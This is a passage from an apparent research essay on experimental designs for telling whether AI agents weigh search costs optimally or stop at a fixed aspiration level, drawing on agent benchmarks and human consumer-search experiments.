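### Costs that nobody stated

Agents differ a lot in how much they search even when the prompt states no price. In that condition of the entity task, Wu and colleagues found that Mistral 3.1 24B never searched, Llama 3.2 3B searched for every entity, and GPT-5.5 searched for 32 percent of them.

Newer agents also differ in how many excess tool calls they make. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can find the item that someone refers to in a conversation. On the tasks they solved, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 6.27 excess calls, Grok 4.1 averaged 0.38, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, which ran in its own harness, averaged 0.25.

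Some of these differences come from the products built around the models. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the median number of web queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok, and notes that harness instructions typically specify how freely agents can issue multiple queries.

Training can also make an agent brief or thorough. *CARE-PO* examined 221 attempts at GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, by two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5. It classified 68 percent of the tool calls as removable, meaning the agent could have dropped them or merged them with others. *CARE-PO* also trained versions of the models to make different numbers of calls. Five of the six versions had higher success rates than the original models while making fewer calls, and the sixth had the same success rate with 58.6 percent fewer calls. Better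 results evidently do not explain why the original models made so many calls.

One way to describe such a habit is as a hidden cost k that the agent adds to the stated cost c. For a brief agent k is positive, and for a thorough one it is negative. If the agent otherwise searches optimally, its threshold satisfies

(100 − R)² = 200c + 200k

Plotting the left side against the stated cost should give a straight line with a slope of 200, and the line's height gives the hidden cost. For example, a hidden cost of 2.5 points gives thresholds of about 75, 70 and 54 at our three stated costs. These differ from the predicted 90, 80 and 60, but the plotted line still has a slope of 200. For an agent with a fixed aspiration level, the line is flat.

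The slope can also fall in between. If the threshold drops only from 85 to 75 as the cost rises from 0.5 to 8, the slope is about 53, as if the agent counted roughly a quarter of the stated cost. People may also under-react to cost. *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) mentions earlier experiments in which people bought too much information when it was expensive, although the evidence is mixed on whether people generally buy too much or too little.

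A strong habit can make an agent's response to cost hard to detect. With a hidden cost of 20, the threshold falls only from 36 to 25 over the same range, a change that is easy to miss in noisy data. With a hidden cost of −2, the agent treats inspections as free at a stated cost of 2 and as a benefit at 0.5. It searches until the step limit at both of these costs, but at a stated cost of 8 its threshold is about 65. An experimenter who tried only the two lower costs would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores cost.

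The school-choice experiments measured curiosity by asking participants what they would pay for information when their chance of admission was zero, so the information could not help them. In our task, the experimenter can run a similar test by planting an option worth 100, the maximum. No further inspection can improve on it, so an agent that understands the task and still pays for another look after finding it is being thorough out of habit.

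### Retrieval and file reading

Few experiments charge agents for each step and vary the charge. Ding and colleagues did so in two tasks, both with Qwen3-8B.

The first was the question-answering task mentioned earlier, in which the model could retrieve one document before each of 1,000 answers. Retrieving multiplied the reward for a correct answer by a factor drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.65. The model was right 22.6 percent of the time if it never retrieved and 57.8 percent if it always did. At these average rates, retrieving raises the expected reward only when the factor is above about 0.39. The range therefore included factors at which the model should usually retrieve and others at which it usually shouldn't.

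With its reasoning mode off, the model retrieved for 97.7 percent of questions, and this rate was nearly constant across all costs. With reasoning on, it retrieved for 61.4 percent, and the rate depended weakly on the cost.

Ding and colleagues then gave the reasoning model an estimate of its chance of answering each question correctly without help. To produce it, they asked the model how confident it was and adjusted that figure using data on how often the model had been right when it was that confident. This adjustment reduced the average calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. With these estimates in the prompt, the model retrieved much more often when the cost of retrieval was low than when it was high.

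Its overall retrieval rate rose only slightly, from 61.4 to 65.3 percent. That rate alone would not have revealed the new sensitivity to cost.

We should be careful about inferring a stopping rule from these results, because the model could look things up only once, which left no series of options across which to track a threshold. A model that retrieves for almost every question could have a very high standard for answering from memory, or it could be in the habit of looking things up first.

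In the second task, the model had to load a data file without knowing three details of its format, such as whether commas or semicolons separated the values. At each step, it could test one detail or write code based on a guess and run it. Each test multiplied the reward by a discount factor between 0.5 and 1. For running code, the factor was that number raised to the power 0.5, 1, 2 or 4. If a test kept 90 percent of the reward, running code kept about 95, 90, 81 or 66 percent.

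Guessing first can make sense when running code uses few resources, because a failed attempt wastes little and its error message may help. The model should test first if running code uses a lot of resources. The file's name gave clues to its format, and the most likely value of each format detail was correct about two-thirds of the time.

Without extra training, Qwen3-8B never ran code before testing, at any of the four cost ratios. After reinforcement learning on tasks with all four ratios, using a reward that included the discounts, the model still tested first in every episode. But when the researchers supplied estimated probabilities for the file formats, even the untrained model varied its first move with the cost.

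The trained model lost little reward through its habit of testing first, averaging 0.259 compared with 0.268 for a version trained with the probability estimates. The difference was statistically significant when code cost less than a test or the same, but not when code cost more, since testing first is then a good policy. To detect a fixed habit, an experiment therefore needs to include costs at which the habit is a bad policy.

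In both tasks the model became more sensitive to cost when it received better information about its chances. Its earlier insensitivity seems to have come at least partly from not knowing what a step would gain.

### The same decision as a game and as coding work

In *AllocBench*, Wang and Xu (2026) tested four models stronger than Qwen3-8B (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol) on the related decision of whether to commit now or wait for more evidence.

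Each session contained 60 maths problems from eight families. Three families came up often and the others rarely. The agent could build at most three reusable tools, each for one family, and it earned a point for every problem a tool covered. If the agent waited until a family appeared a second time before building a tool for it, it lost one point but was less likely to waste a tool on a rare family. The researchers also presented the same sequences as a game in which the agent chose which colours of ball to keep.

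In the game, Opus 4.8 made 4 percent of its commitments the first time it saw a colour. When it had to write working scripts, it made 99 percent of its commitments the first time it saw a problem family. The share rose from 24 to 100 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 28 to 100 for Haiku 4.5, and from 15 to 88 for GPT-5.4-mini.

The main experiment capped the number of tools, but a variant added a visible price for building one. Changing the price affected choices in the abstract game but not choices that required code.

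This result means that an agent's sensitivity to cost in our search task can depend on how the experimenter presents the problem. An agent that raises and lowers its threshold correctly in a game about numbered boxes may still ignore the same costs when it compares suppliers. The experimenter should vary the cost in both versions and avoid drawing conclusions about one from the other.

The models' written reasoning is a clue to what changed. In the game, Opus 4.8 wrote that it was too early to commit and that it was still gathering information. When writing scripts, it focused on the immediate problem and mentioned the budget only when it was nearly gone.

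### The costly-reveal game

The largest comparison between models and people comes from a game in which players spend points to uncover information. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) adapted it from an experiment with human participants in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*. A player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The prizes are worth different numbers of points, and a grid hides how many of each prize every basket contains. Before choosing, the player can reveal one cell at a time, usually for 2 points.

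The preprint covered eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The published version, *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026), added newer ones. It covered fourteen models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families, according to Dolan's news report, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (2026).

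In the preprint's basic game, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without revealing anything. GPT-4o mini often revealed many cells, and the number tended to be a multiple of five, as if it were uncovering whole rows or columns. GPT-4o mini averaged 143 points after costs, less than the 150 expected from choosing at random. People averaged 161 and GPT-4o 163, while optimal play would have earned about 184.

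The basic game used only one cost, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o mini ignored the cost. The model might have revealed fewer cells at 8 points each, and GPT-3.5 Turbo might have revealed some at half a point. Revealing too many cells shows that a model searches badly at the stated cost, but testing whether it responds to cost at all requires at least one other cost.

Each reveal cost 2 points in three of the preprint's four experiments. The fourth, on highlighting, started at 3 points but also used a different grid, so comparing it with the others would not separate the effect of the cost from that of the grid. Within that experiment, the researchers lowered the cost from 3 points to 1 for one randomly chosen prize and kept it at 3 for the others.

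This does change the cost, but it tests where players look first. People began with the cheaper row 81 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent when all prices were equal. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 98 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93 percent. According to Dolan, when the highlight pointed to a poor choice, 57 percent of people still followed it, compared with 83 to 100 percent for most models. The models could evidently detect a low price, but many didn't weigh it against how useful the information was.

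In the published study, recent reasoning models could come closer to human behaviour, but they did so inconsistently and used a lot of computation. An experimenter could adapt the game by keeping the same grids and charging 0.5, 2 or 8 points per reveal. The predictions would need a separate calculation, because the formula for R assumes that one inspection reveals a basket's full value, while each cell in the game reveals only part of it.

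### When the threshold doesn't move

If an agent stops at 80 whether each inspection costs 0.5, 2 or 8 points, that is evidence against cost-optimal search and fits a fixed aspiration level. It also fits an agent that overlooked the cost, misunderstood how the score works, or couldn't work out what another inspection was worth.

As a simple first check, the experimenter can show the agent an option worth 70 in a copy of the conversation and ask what its score would be if it took that option now, and what it would be if it looked once more and found nothing better. The costly-reveal game included a quiz and practice rounds before the scored games. A correct answer shows that the agent can use the cost in a calculation when asked, but not that it thought about the cost while searching.

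For that, the experimenter needs a decision in which any agent that notices the cost should respond to it. The experimenter could, for example, provide two tools that reveal options from the same distribution, one for 2 points and the other for 3. Both types of agent have a reason to use the cheaper tool. If the agent consistently does so, even when the experimenter swaps the tools' names and positions, it has noticed the cost. If its threshold then stays at 80 when both prices rise fourfold, we can be fairly confident that it knows the cost but doesn't use it to decide when to stop.

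If the agent picks the tools at random, we can learn little from the flat threshold. The experimenter can make the cost easier to notice by displaying the points spent so far and the net score from stopping now, without giving any advice.

An agent may notice the cost of another inspection but fail to estimate the gain. The results of Ding and colleagues suggest giving the agent that estimate. For example, when its best option so far is worth 70, the harness could state that the next inspection would add 4.5 points on average. If the agent's threshold now falls as the cost rises, the agent was willing to weigh cost against gain but had trouble calculating the gain. If the threshold stays the same, a fixed aspiration level becomes more plausible. This condition nearly tells the agent the cost-optimal rule, so it shows what the agent can do with help and shouldn't replace the original test.

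An extreme cost, such as 50 points per inspection, is also worth trying. The reservation value is then zero, so the agent should take the first option it sees. Holding out for 80 would cost 250 points on average for an option worth about 90. Some agents may keep a fixed level at ordinary costs but abandon it at this one. If so, the experimenter should report the range of costs over which the level held.

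If the threshold does move, the experimenter should check why, because the agent might simply take a high cost in the prompt as a hint to be brief. The experimenter can test this with a cost that doesn't affect the agent's score. For instance, the instructions could say that each data sheet costs the supplier 8 points to prepare but costs the agent only 2. An agent that cares only about its own score should still stop at 80. If its threshold falls towards 60, it is reacting to the supplier's cost, perhaps because it wants to spare the supplier or because any mention of a high cost makes it search less. The experimenter could measure how much of the original response came from this by changing the supplier's cost while keeping the agent's at 2.

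## Shifting the quality of the options

If the experimenter changes the options' values and keeps the search cost constant, the agent can't take a higher cost as a hint to be brief. A cost-optimal agent's threshold for accepting an option should change with those values, while a fixed aspiration level should not.

### Three changes to the range

Suppose values are spread evenly between a and b, and the best option so far is worth y. One more look then gains (b − y)²/(2(b − a)) on average. Setting this equal to the cost c gives

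R = b − √(2(b − a)c)

provided that R is not below a. The table compares a cost-optimal agent with one whose aspiration level is always 80.

| Option values | Cost per inspection | Cost-optimal threshold | Average inspections | Average net score | Fixed threshold | Average inspections | Average net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 2 | 80 | 5 | 80 | 80 | 5 | 80 |
| 50 to 150 | 2 | 130 | 5 | 130 | 80 | 1.4 | 112 |
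| 0 to 90 | 2 | 71 | 4.7 | 71 | 80 | 9 | 67 |
| 0 to 200 | 4 | 160 | 5 | 160 | 80 | 1.7 | 133 |

Moving the range to 50–150 adds 50 points to every option. The cost-optimal threshold also rises by 50, so the agent using it searches for as long as before. The agent with the fixed level now finds 70 percent of options acceptable and usually stops at the first one. Half of all options fall between 80 and 130, where the fixed-level agent stops and the cost-optimal agent keeps searching. The first inspection therefore separates the agents in about half of the episodes, and the experimenter hardly needs planted options.

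An agent that became hasty when it saw unfamiliar numbers would also stop early on the 50–150 range. The 0–90 range helps tell it apart from an agent with a fixed level of 80, which searches longer there. Only one option in nine is worth 80 or more, so the fixed-level agent needs nine inspections on average, while the cost-optimal agent needs slightly fewer than before. Planting an option does help here, since only one in ten falls between 71 and 80. A planted 75 works well because the cost-optimal agent takes it, while an agent that holds out for 80 gives up about 8 points on average.

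On the 0–200 range, the values and the cost have both doubled, so only the units have changed. An agent that weighs cost against gain should stop at the same place relative to the range. An agent with a fixed level searches less, but so might an agent that cuts its search short whenever the cost rises. To tell them apart, the experimenter should look at which options each agent accepts. An agent that consistently takes an 85 and passes over a 75 is still using the old level of 80.

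### Standards that move with the range

These three changes can rule out a fixed aspiration level, but an agent can pass all three with a simple rule that ignores cost. For example, an agent that takes any option in the top fifth of the distribution has thresholds of 130, 72 and 160, practically the same as the cost-optimal ones. Its standard depends on what is available, so it isn't using first-acceptable stopping, but it never compares the gain from another look with the cost.

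To detect this agent, the experimenter can widen the range of values without changing the cost. With values from 0 to 400 and a cost of 2, the cost-optimal threshold is 360 and the average search takes ten inspections. The top-fifth agent stops at 320, after an average of five. If the experimenter plants a 340, the top-fifth agent will accept it, while a cost-optimal agent will keep searching. Multiplying all the values by four has the same effect on the optimal search as dividing the cost by four, but the cost in the prompt stays at 2.

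The upper end of the distribution matters most, because inspecting another option helps only if it turns out to be better. Wan and colleagues point out that a heavier upper tail raises the reservation value. Suppose one option in ten is worth 200 and the others are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A cost-optimal agent passes over even a 100, because a one-in-ten chance of gaining another 100 points is worth 10 points and an inspection costs 2. Its reservation value is 180, so it searches until it finds a 200, which takes ten inspections on average. The top-fifth agent accepts anything above about 89. After inspection costs, it averages 137 points against the optimal 180, and a loss that large is hard to explain as indifference between the two strategies.

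People seem to use relative standards to a surprising degree. In the experiment by Karle and colleagues, participants looked for the lowest price of a fictitious product in up to 100 online shops. To see each price, they had to copy out a 16-digit code, which took roughly a minute and a half. They kept the difference between the highest possible price and the price they paid. Prices were spread evenly from $2 to $4 for one group and from $14 to $28 for another, and two more groups had price ranges in between.

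The potential savings were seven times as large at the highest scale as at the lowest, but each price took the same effort to check. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and their time for one search was worth about 16 cents, based on what they said they could earn elsewhere. At that cost, the formula for uniform distributions implies about 2.5 searches at the lowest scale and 6.6 at the highest. Participants who searched at all averaged 2.9 and 3.5 searches, respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant.

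A fixed standard for savings doesn't fit these results either. Someone content to save $1 would need two searches on average when prices ran from $2 to $4, but barely more than one when they ran from $14 to $28. The workers behaved more as if they wanted a certain fraction of the possible savings. Students at the University of Innsbruck came closer to cost-optimal search. Their average rose from 7.0 to 11.5 searches over another sevenfold increase, which is about 1.6 times as many, compared with the 2.6 or so that the formula predicts.

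Karle and colleagues explain the pattern as a change in how people perceive money: a given saving may look smaller when the price is high, or when the range of prices is wide. To separate these two effects, they also raised prices from $2–4 to $26–28 without widening the range, using participants from another online platform, Prolific. This is close to our move from 0–100 to 50–150. The possible savings did not change, so a cost-optimal searcher should have behaved the same way at both levels, but participants obtained 71 percent of the possible savings at the lower level and 63 percent at the higher one. The drop was statistically significant but small compared with what a fixed price limit would have produced, since a shopper who refused to pay more than $3 would never have bought anything at the higher level.

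Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may also judge a saving by its percentage. Testing only whether an AI agent's threshold moves with the range would therefore be a mistake. For the same reason, I expect the 0–400 range to be more revealing than the 50–150 range.

### When the agent has to learn the distribution

So far the agent has known what the options are worth on average and how much they vary. An agent in a real shop often doesn't, which makes its behaviour much harder to interpret. Suppose it knows only that values lie between 0 and 100 and average 50. If it believes that every option is worth close to 50, its reservation value at a cost of 2 is about 48. If it believes that half of the options are worth 0 and half are worth 100, its reservation value is 96. Sato and Shirakawa show that every reservation value in between is also optimal under some belief.

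A further complication is that an agent that doesn't know the distribution of options learns about it during the search. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) explains that each option the agent sees then changes both what it can fall back on and what it expects to find next. A poor option, for example, suggests that the remaining options are poor as well.

For example, the agent could be told that it is equally likely to be in an ordinary market, where values run from 0 to 100, or a good market, where they run from 50 to 150. Each look costs 2 points in both. A cost-optimal agent starts with a threshold of 130, the reservation value in the good market, because any value above 100 proves that it is in that market. Values between 50 and 100 are equally likely in both markets, so even if the agent's best option is worth 100, another look adds 6.25 points on average,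 which is more than the cost. But if the first option is worth 34, the agent must be in the ordinary market, and its threshold drops to 80.

An adapting aspiration level can produce nearly the same numbers. If it starts at 130 and closes half the gap to the best value seen, it falls to 82 after the 34. An observer who saw either agent reject a 34 and then accept a 90 might say it had lowered its standards after a disappointment. That would be accurate for the agent with the aspiration level, but the other agent accepted the 90 because it had learned something about the market.

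The observer also sees mostly declines in the agent's threshold, which economists call a selection effect. In many models of search with learning, an option good enough to raise the searcher's threshold is also good enough to accept, so the search ends before the observer can see the higher threshold. Similarly, an adapting aspiration level can rise only if the agent sees good options without taking them, for instance in practice rounds or because it insists on comparing several options first.

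### Separating learning from adapting

The simplest way to distinguish the two is to tell the agent the distribution. An agent that knows it is in the ordinary market learns nothing from a 34, so it should still pass over a planted 70. An agent whose level drops from 80 after seeing the 34 takes the 70.

With the two markets, the experimenter can also give the agent poor first options that differ little in value but a lot in how much information they give about the market. A 48 can only come from the ordinary market, but a 52 could come from either. If the second option is worth 95, the learning agent takes it after a 48 but keeps looking after a 52. The adapting agent reacts to disappointment, which is nearly the same in both cases, so its level falls to 89 or 91 and it takes the 95 both times.

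The experimenter can also ask the agent, in a copy of the conversation, what it expects the next option to be worth. If its threshold falls but its expectation stays the same, learning is not a good explanation. If the agent has been told the distribution, its expectation shouldn't change, and if it does, the agent may not believe the instructions.

If the markets overlap less, a cost-optimal agent should accept some first options and reject better ones. Suppose the better market runs from 90 to 190 instead. A first option worth 85 must come from the ordinary market, where it is above the reservation value, so the agent should accept it. A first option worth 120 must come from the better market, where the reservation value is 170, so the agent should keep looking. An agent that compares the first option with a single threshold can't make both choices, whether its threshold is fixed or adapts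 later.

Cox and Oaxaca (2000), in *Good News and Bad News*, tested people in situations of this kind by having them search for a job over a limited number of periods. In some conditions, participants did not know the distribution of wage offers. In some of these conditions, the best strategy had a lowest acceptable wage in every period. In others it did not, because a high offer could raise the searcher's expectations so much that the offer itself looked poor by comparison. Earlier experiments had found behaviour consistent with search theory, and Cox and Oaxaca found the same whether or not participants knew the distribution and whether or not a lowest acceptable wage existed.

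That is encouraging for the theory, but their experiment recorded whether people accepted or rejected offers, so people's thresholds can only be inferred. A person with the wrong threshold can still make the right decision about most offers.

### What people do when they are learning

In *Learning while shopping*, Casner (2020) measured participants' thresholds directly. The 81 participants drew values between 0 and 700 at a cost of 5 per draw. Before each draw, they stated their threshold, the lowest value they would accept. A draw above the threshold ended the search. After a draw below it, they could state a new threshold and draw again, or pay 5 to take the best value found so far.

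Every participant searched under two conditions. In the known condition, they knew that the values followed a bell curve (cut off at 0 and 700) with an average of 350 and a standard deviation of 100. In the learning condition, the computer chose a new average between 150 and 550 for each search and did not reveal it, but participants knew how it chose. The optimal threshold was a constant 475 in the known condition. In the learning condition, it started at 593, by Casner's main calculation, then fell by an amount that depended on the draws.

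Participants' thresholds fell in both conditions, but faster when they had to learn the distribution. About half of the searches with a known distribution showed a downward trend, as did about 70 percent of those with an unknown one, so learning can't explain all of the decline. Earlier researchers had suggested that people lower their thresholds because they get tired, or because they count money already spent on the search as part of the cost of the next draw. Each draw cost the same in both conditions, so Casner attributes the difference between the conditions to information, although he allows that the harder task may also have been more tiring.

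People's reactions to individual draws gave better evidence of learning. A low draw made participants more likely to lower their threshold and a high draw made them more likely to raise it, but this effect was significant only when the distribution was unknown. An adapting aspiration level would respond to draws in both conditions. The results did not separate the two explanations perfectly, because a draw just below the threshold made people more likely to raise it. Casner suggests that such near misses reminded them that they might have to settle for little.

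Learning did not make people's thresholds optimal. Their first thresholds missed the optimum by 85 points on average when they knew the distribution and by 185 when they didn't. In a questionnaire, some said they set a high threshold until they had seen enough draws to judge the distribution. Others said they had lowered theirs because the task was harder and they didn't want to draw many times.

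Casner classified 25 of the 81 participants as regular users of the first strategy because, in at least two of the five searches that counted for payment, they set a threshold above 400 and kept it through at least the second draw. People who often did this earned more than the others, although it isn't optimal. An ideal learner updates after every draw, and working out the ideal thresholds took a computer nearly an hour. When Casner raised the cost of a draw from 5 to 25 in further sessions, only 4 of 72 participants met the same definition.

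An AI agent could use a similar strategy, and it would then seem to have a fixed standard during its first two or three inspections. To see the threshold move, the experimenter would have to include episodes with several poor options in a row. It also makes sense to copy Casner's comparison and show the agent identical sequences with and without the stated distribution. Any effect of search length alone, such as that of a growing context, should then appear in both versions.

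In a larger experiment, showing people the price distribution made surprisingly little difference. *Evaluating Search Cost Models* (Düll, Karle and colleagues, 2025) used the same code-copying task with prices from $3 to $6, which were spread evenly, mostly high or mostly low, depending on the group. Some participants saw a chart of the distribution throughout the search, while others knew only that no price was above $6. In four of five comparisons, the chart had no significant effect on the number of searches or the price paid. The exception was a Prolific group with mostly low prices, who searched an average of 2.97 shops with the chart and 6.55 without it, possibly because people who had not seen the chart hoped for prices below $3.

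With the chart, Mechanical Turk workers averaged 20.6 searches when prices were mostly high and 13.8 when they were mostly low. A person with a fixed price limit would also have to search longer when fewer shops met it, so this result does not favour cost-optimal search. Multiplying the evenly spread prices by five is a more informative test. The average barely changed, at 10.55 searches compared with 10.49. Under cost-optimal search, it would have been more than twice as high.

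Casner's results and those of Düll and colleagues need not conflict. A threshold can fall during a search without changing the average number of searches much. Casner's participants also knew what kinds of market were possible, while participants without the chart in the other experiment had to guess. An experiment with AI agents should tell them which markets are possible, for example that they are in one of two described markets, because an optimal learner has a definite threshold only if it has this information.

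### Standards that adapt over many searches

An aspiration level can also adapt from one search to the next, and may then reach the optimum without any calculation of costs and gains. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes such a method for a related problem, in which a player repeatedly draws random payoffs from a distribution it does not know. The player tries a threshold, measures the average payoff, and uses that average as its next threshold.

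The same method works in the running example, where the reservation value equals the average net score from optimal search. An agent that starts with a threshold of 60 earns 75 points per episode on average. If it moves its threshold to 75, it earns 79.5. At 79.5 it earns 79.99, so after three rounds of adjustment its threshold is practically 80. (In practice it would need many episodes per round to measure the averages.)

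Starting each episode in a new conversation prevents an agent from doing this during the experiment, but it may already have done so in training. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of searches with values from 0 to 100 could develop a habit of accepting anything worth 80 or more. It would look cost-optimal on that range, but a move to 50–150 would expose the habit unless the agent had trained on that range too. Tests should therefore use ranges and units that are unlikely to resemble the agent's training tasks.

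### Knowing how and doing so

An agent that fails to move its threshold may be unable to work out the new one, or it may be able to but not do so. The three-box task of Ding and colleagues helps separate these possibilities. In it, an agent can check boxes for a prize before committing to one, and each check multiplies the reward by a discount factor. That factor and the probabilities vary from problem to problem.

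In one problem, the boxes had probabilities of 4, 68 and 28 percent, and the factor was 0.2. Choosing the likeliest box immediately earns 0.68 of the prize on average, while checking first earns at most 0.2. If the factor were 0.9, checking that box first would be better, earning 0.87 on average. A fixed rule such as "commit once a box is more likely than not" therefore fails on some of the problems.

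When Qwen3-8B was given the probabilities and could reason first, it matched the optimal strategy 94 percent of the time and received an average reward of 0.625, close to the optimal 0.649. Even this small model could evidently do the required calculation. Without the probabilities, it matched the optimal strategy 23 percent of the time and received an average reward of 0.476.

The 23 percent is a poor measure of the model's default behaviour, because the optimal strategy always begins with the most likely box, and an agent that doesn't know the probabilities can pick that box first only by luck. Even a perfect reasoner would match the optimal strategy in only about a third of cases. In the problem above, the model assumed that all three boxes were equally likely, calculated that an immediate guess was worth 0.33 and a check only 0.13, and decided to guess. Guessing was correct under that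 assumption, so the model weighed the cost properly but lacked the information to choose the right box.

The results with reasoning switched off are better evidence of the model's default behavior. It had the probabilities but averaged only 0.436, less than when it reasoned without them. In the same problem, it did not use the probabilities. It checked the box with a 4 percent chance, then the one with a 68 percent chance, and finally chose the third. A prize found that way would have been worth only 0.04.

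Today's leading models are far stronger than Qwen3-8B and could almost certainly solve a problem with three boxes. It is less certain that they use this ability in ordinary work, because the stronger models in *AllocBench* waited for evidence in a game about coloured balls but mostly committed immediately when they had to write code.

In the supplier task, the experimenter can state the distribution or leave the agent to learn it, and can allow reasoning or switch it off, which makes four versions. If the agent moves its threshold from 80 to 130 only when it can reason about a stated distribution, it can search optimally but needs both the distribution and the reasoning. If it stays at 80 even in that version, the experimenter can ask it in a separate conversation to calculate the best threshold for the 50–150 range. An agent that answers 130 but still accepts an 85 in the task can work out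 the best threshold but isn't using it. When the agent has to learn the distribution, the fair comparison is with an ideal learner that has the same information.

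## Randomizing the order of options

An experimenter can also keep the costs and values fixed and change only the order in which the agent sees the options. The order should not affect its choice if the agent compares every option first, but it determines which options the agent sees if it stops early.

Suppose four options are worth 34, 62, 85 and 93, look alike until the agent opens them, and cost 2 points each to inspect. An agent that inspects everything takes the 93 in every order. An agent with a fixed aspiration level of 80 takes the 85 or the 93, whichever it meets first, so over many random orders it takes each about half the time. A cost-optimal agent does the same, because its reservation value is also 80. It also has no reason to depart from the order of the list, since, as Sato and Shirakawa note, any search order is optimal when all the options have the same reservation value.

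A choice that depends on the order is evidence that the agent didn't compare every option, but it doesn't favour either stopping rule, though researchers often treat order dependence as the mark of satisficing. *A Satisficing Choice Model* (Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe, 2012) recorded which products people looked at and which they chose. In its model, a product has to be acceptable on every feature, so a low price can't make up for a poor feature, and the choice depends on the order in which the person evaluates the products. The model predicted choices held back for testing better than a multinomial logit, a standard model in which people weigh up all the options and their order doesn't matter.

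Stüttgen and co-authors report strong support for the satisficing stopping rule. Their model outperformed the logit, which is a good reason to doubt that people compared every option. But this doesn't show that people ignored the cost of looking, because a cost-optimal searcher's choices would also have depended on the order of the options.

*A simple satisficing model* (Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus, 2022) reports that participants in this experiment stopped looking for new products once they had found a satisfactory one, but also that they went on searching afterwards, perhaps to confirm their choice. Both could be true if they went back over products they had already seen. An AI agent may do this too, so the log should separate first inspections from repeat visits.

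Randomizing the order still helps rule out other explanations, such as the agent lowering its standard after seeing poor options early. But to tell the two main rules apart, the experimenter also has to change something else. Either making inspection free or labelling the options will work.

### Ten options and free inspection

Suppose the agent can inspect up to ten options without penalty and can take any of them at the end. The ten values are 12, 23, 34, 41, 55, 62, 71, 84, 88 and 96, and the experimenter shuffles them for each episode.

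A cost-optimal agent won't settle for the 84 or the 88 while unopened options remain, so it takes the 96 in every order. An agent with a fixed level of 80 takes the 84, the 88 or the 96, each in about a third of episodes, and opens 2.75 options on average. The chance that this agent takes the 96 in ten episodes in a row is about 1 in 59,000.

The choices are more informative here than the number of inspections. Once the agent holds the 96, another inspection would add only 0.08 points on average if the values were fresh draws between 0 and 100, so an agent that stops there gives up almost nothing.

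If the agent takes the 96 in every order, it doesn't have a fixed level of 88 or lower. A fixed level of 90 would produce the same choices, however, because only the 96 meets it. The experimenter can test for higher levels by replacing the top three values with 97, 98 and 99, but then there is so little to gain that an agent might reasonably not keep searching.

A choice that depends on the order is harder to interpret, because the agent may apply a hidden penalty to each inspection even if inspecting doesn't lower its score. With a penalty of 2 points per inspection, its reservation value is 80, and it behaves exactly like the agent with the fixed level. Any penalty above about 0.7 points is enough to make it accept the 88.

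One remedy is to pay for inspections. If each new option earns the agent 5 points, then with the 84 in hand the next look is worth about 6.3 points, counting both the payment and the chance of something better. An agent that still stops at the 84 would need a hidden cost larger than that to be searching optimally. (The agent might read the payment as a request to look at everything, so the experimenter should run the free version too.)

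The step limit also has to leave room for all ten inspections. In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues tracked people's eyes while they chose quickly from a display. In their model of optimal search with no search cost, a person looks at as many items as time allows and takes the best one seen. The items seen depend on where the search starts, so the order can change even this person's choice. Reutskaja and colleagues found that a hybrid of this model and satisficing fitted best.

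### Labels that predict quality

So far the options have looked alike before inspection, but in real shops an agent can usually see a brand, a price or a star rating before it opens a page. If this information predicts quality, a cost-optimal agent has to decide where to look first as well as when to stop.

Weitzman's rule covers both decisions. Each option now has its own reservation value, calculated as before, and the agent opens options in descending order of that value. It stops when the best value it has found exceeds the reservation value of every unopened option, and it takes that best value, even if it came from an option opened earlier. The order of the list is irrelevant because, as *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) points out, nothing outside the problem dictates an order, and each reservation value depends only on that option's own distribution and cost.

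An option's reservation value can be high even when its average is low. Suppose our agent can choose between a steady supplier, whose quality scores are spread evenly between 55 and 80, and a variable one, whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The agent has to open a supplier's data sheet before choosing that supplier.

| | Average score | Reservation value at a cost of 2 | Reservation value at a cost of 12.5 |
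|---|---|---|---|
| Steady supplier | 67.5 | 70 | 55 |
| Variable supplier | 50 | 80 | 50 |

At a cost of 2, the agent should open the variable supplier first, although its average is 17.5 points lower. If the score is 90, the agent can stop. If it is 20, the agent has lost only 2 points and can still open the steady supplier. At a cost of 12.5, the agent would lose too many points if the variable supplier scored 20. It should open the steady supplier first and stop there, since every score it could find there is above 50.

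An agent that works down the list opens whichever supplier comes first. One that goes by averages opens the steady supplier at both costs, and one that goes by the highest possible score opens the variable supplier at both.

An agent that stops at the first acceptable option can inspect the options in any order. If its fixed level is 75, it might sensibly start with the variable supplier, which has a 25 percent chance of reaching that level, against 20 percent for the steady one. Those chances don't depend on the cost of inspection, so the agent would start with the same supplier whether inspection costs 2 points or 12.5, while a cost-optimal agent would have a reason to switch.

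An agent might also switch because a high cost makes it avoid risk. The experimenter can check for this by letting the variable supplier's scores range from 0 to 130. Its average is still below the steady supplier's, but its reservation value is now 73 even at a cost of 12.5. A cost-optimal agent should open the variable supplier first at both costs, while an agent that avoids risk when the cost is high will still switch to the steady one.

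One weakness of this test is that the agent loses little by opening the wrong supplier first. With the original two suppliers, it loses about half a point when inspections cost 2 and 2.4 points when they cost 12.5. The test also measures only which supplier the agent opens first. An agent could choose its order well and then stop at the first score above a fixed level, so the experimenter still has to examine its stopping decisions separately.

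### Weitzman's rule in the laboratory

People follow this rule only roughly. In *Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris gave 60 participants 100 rounds each with two boxes. The risky box had a 25 percent chance of containing 100 coins and was otherwise empty. The safe box had a 50 percent chance of containing X coins. X varied from 41 to 99, and participants saw its value before each round. Opening a box cost 20 coins.

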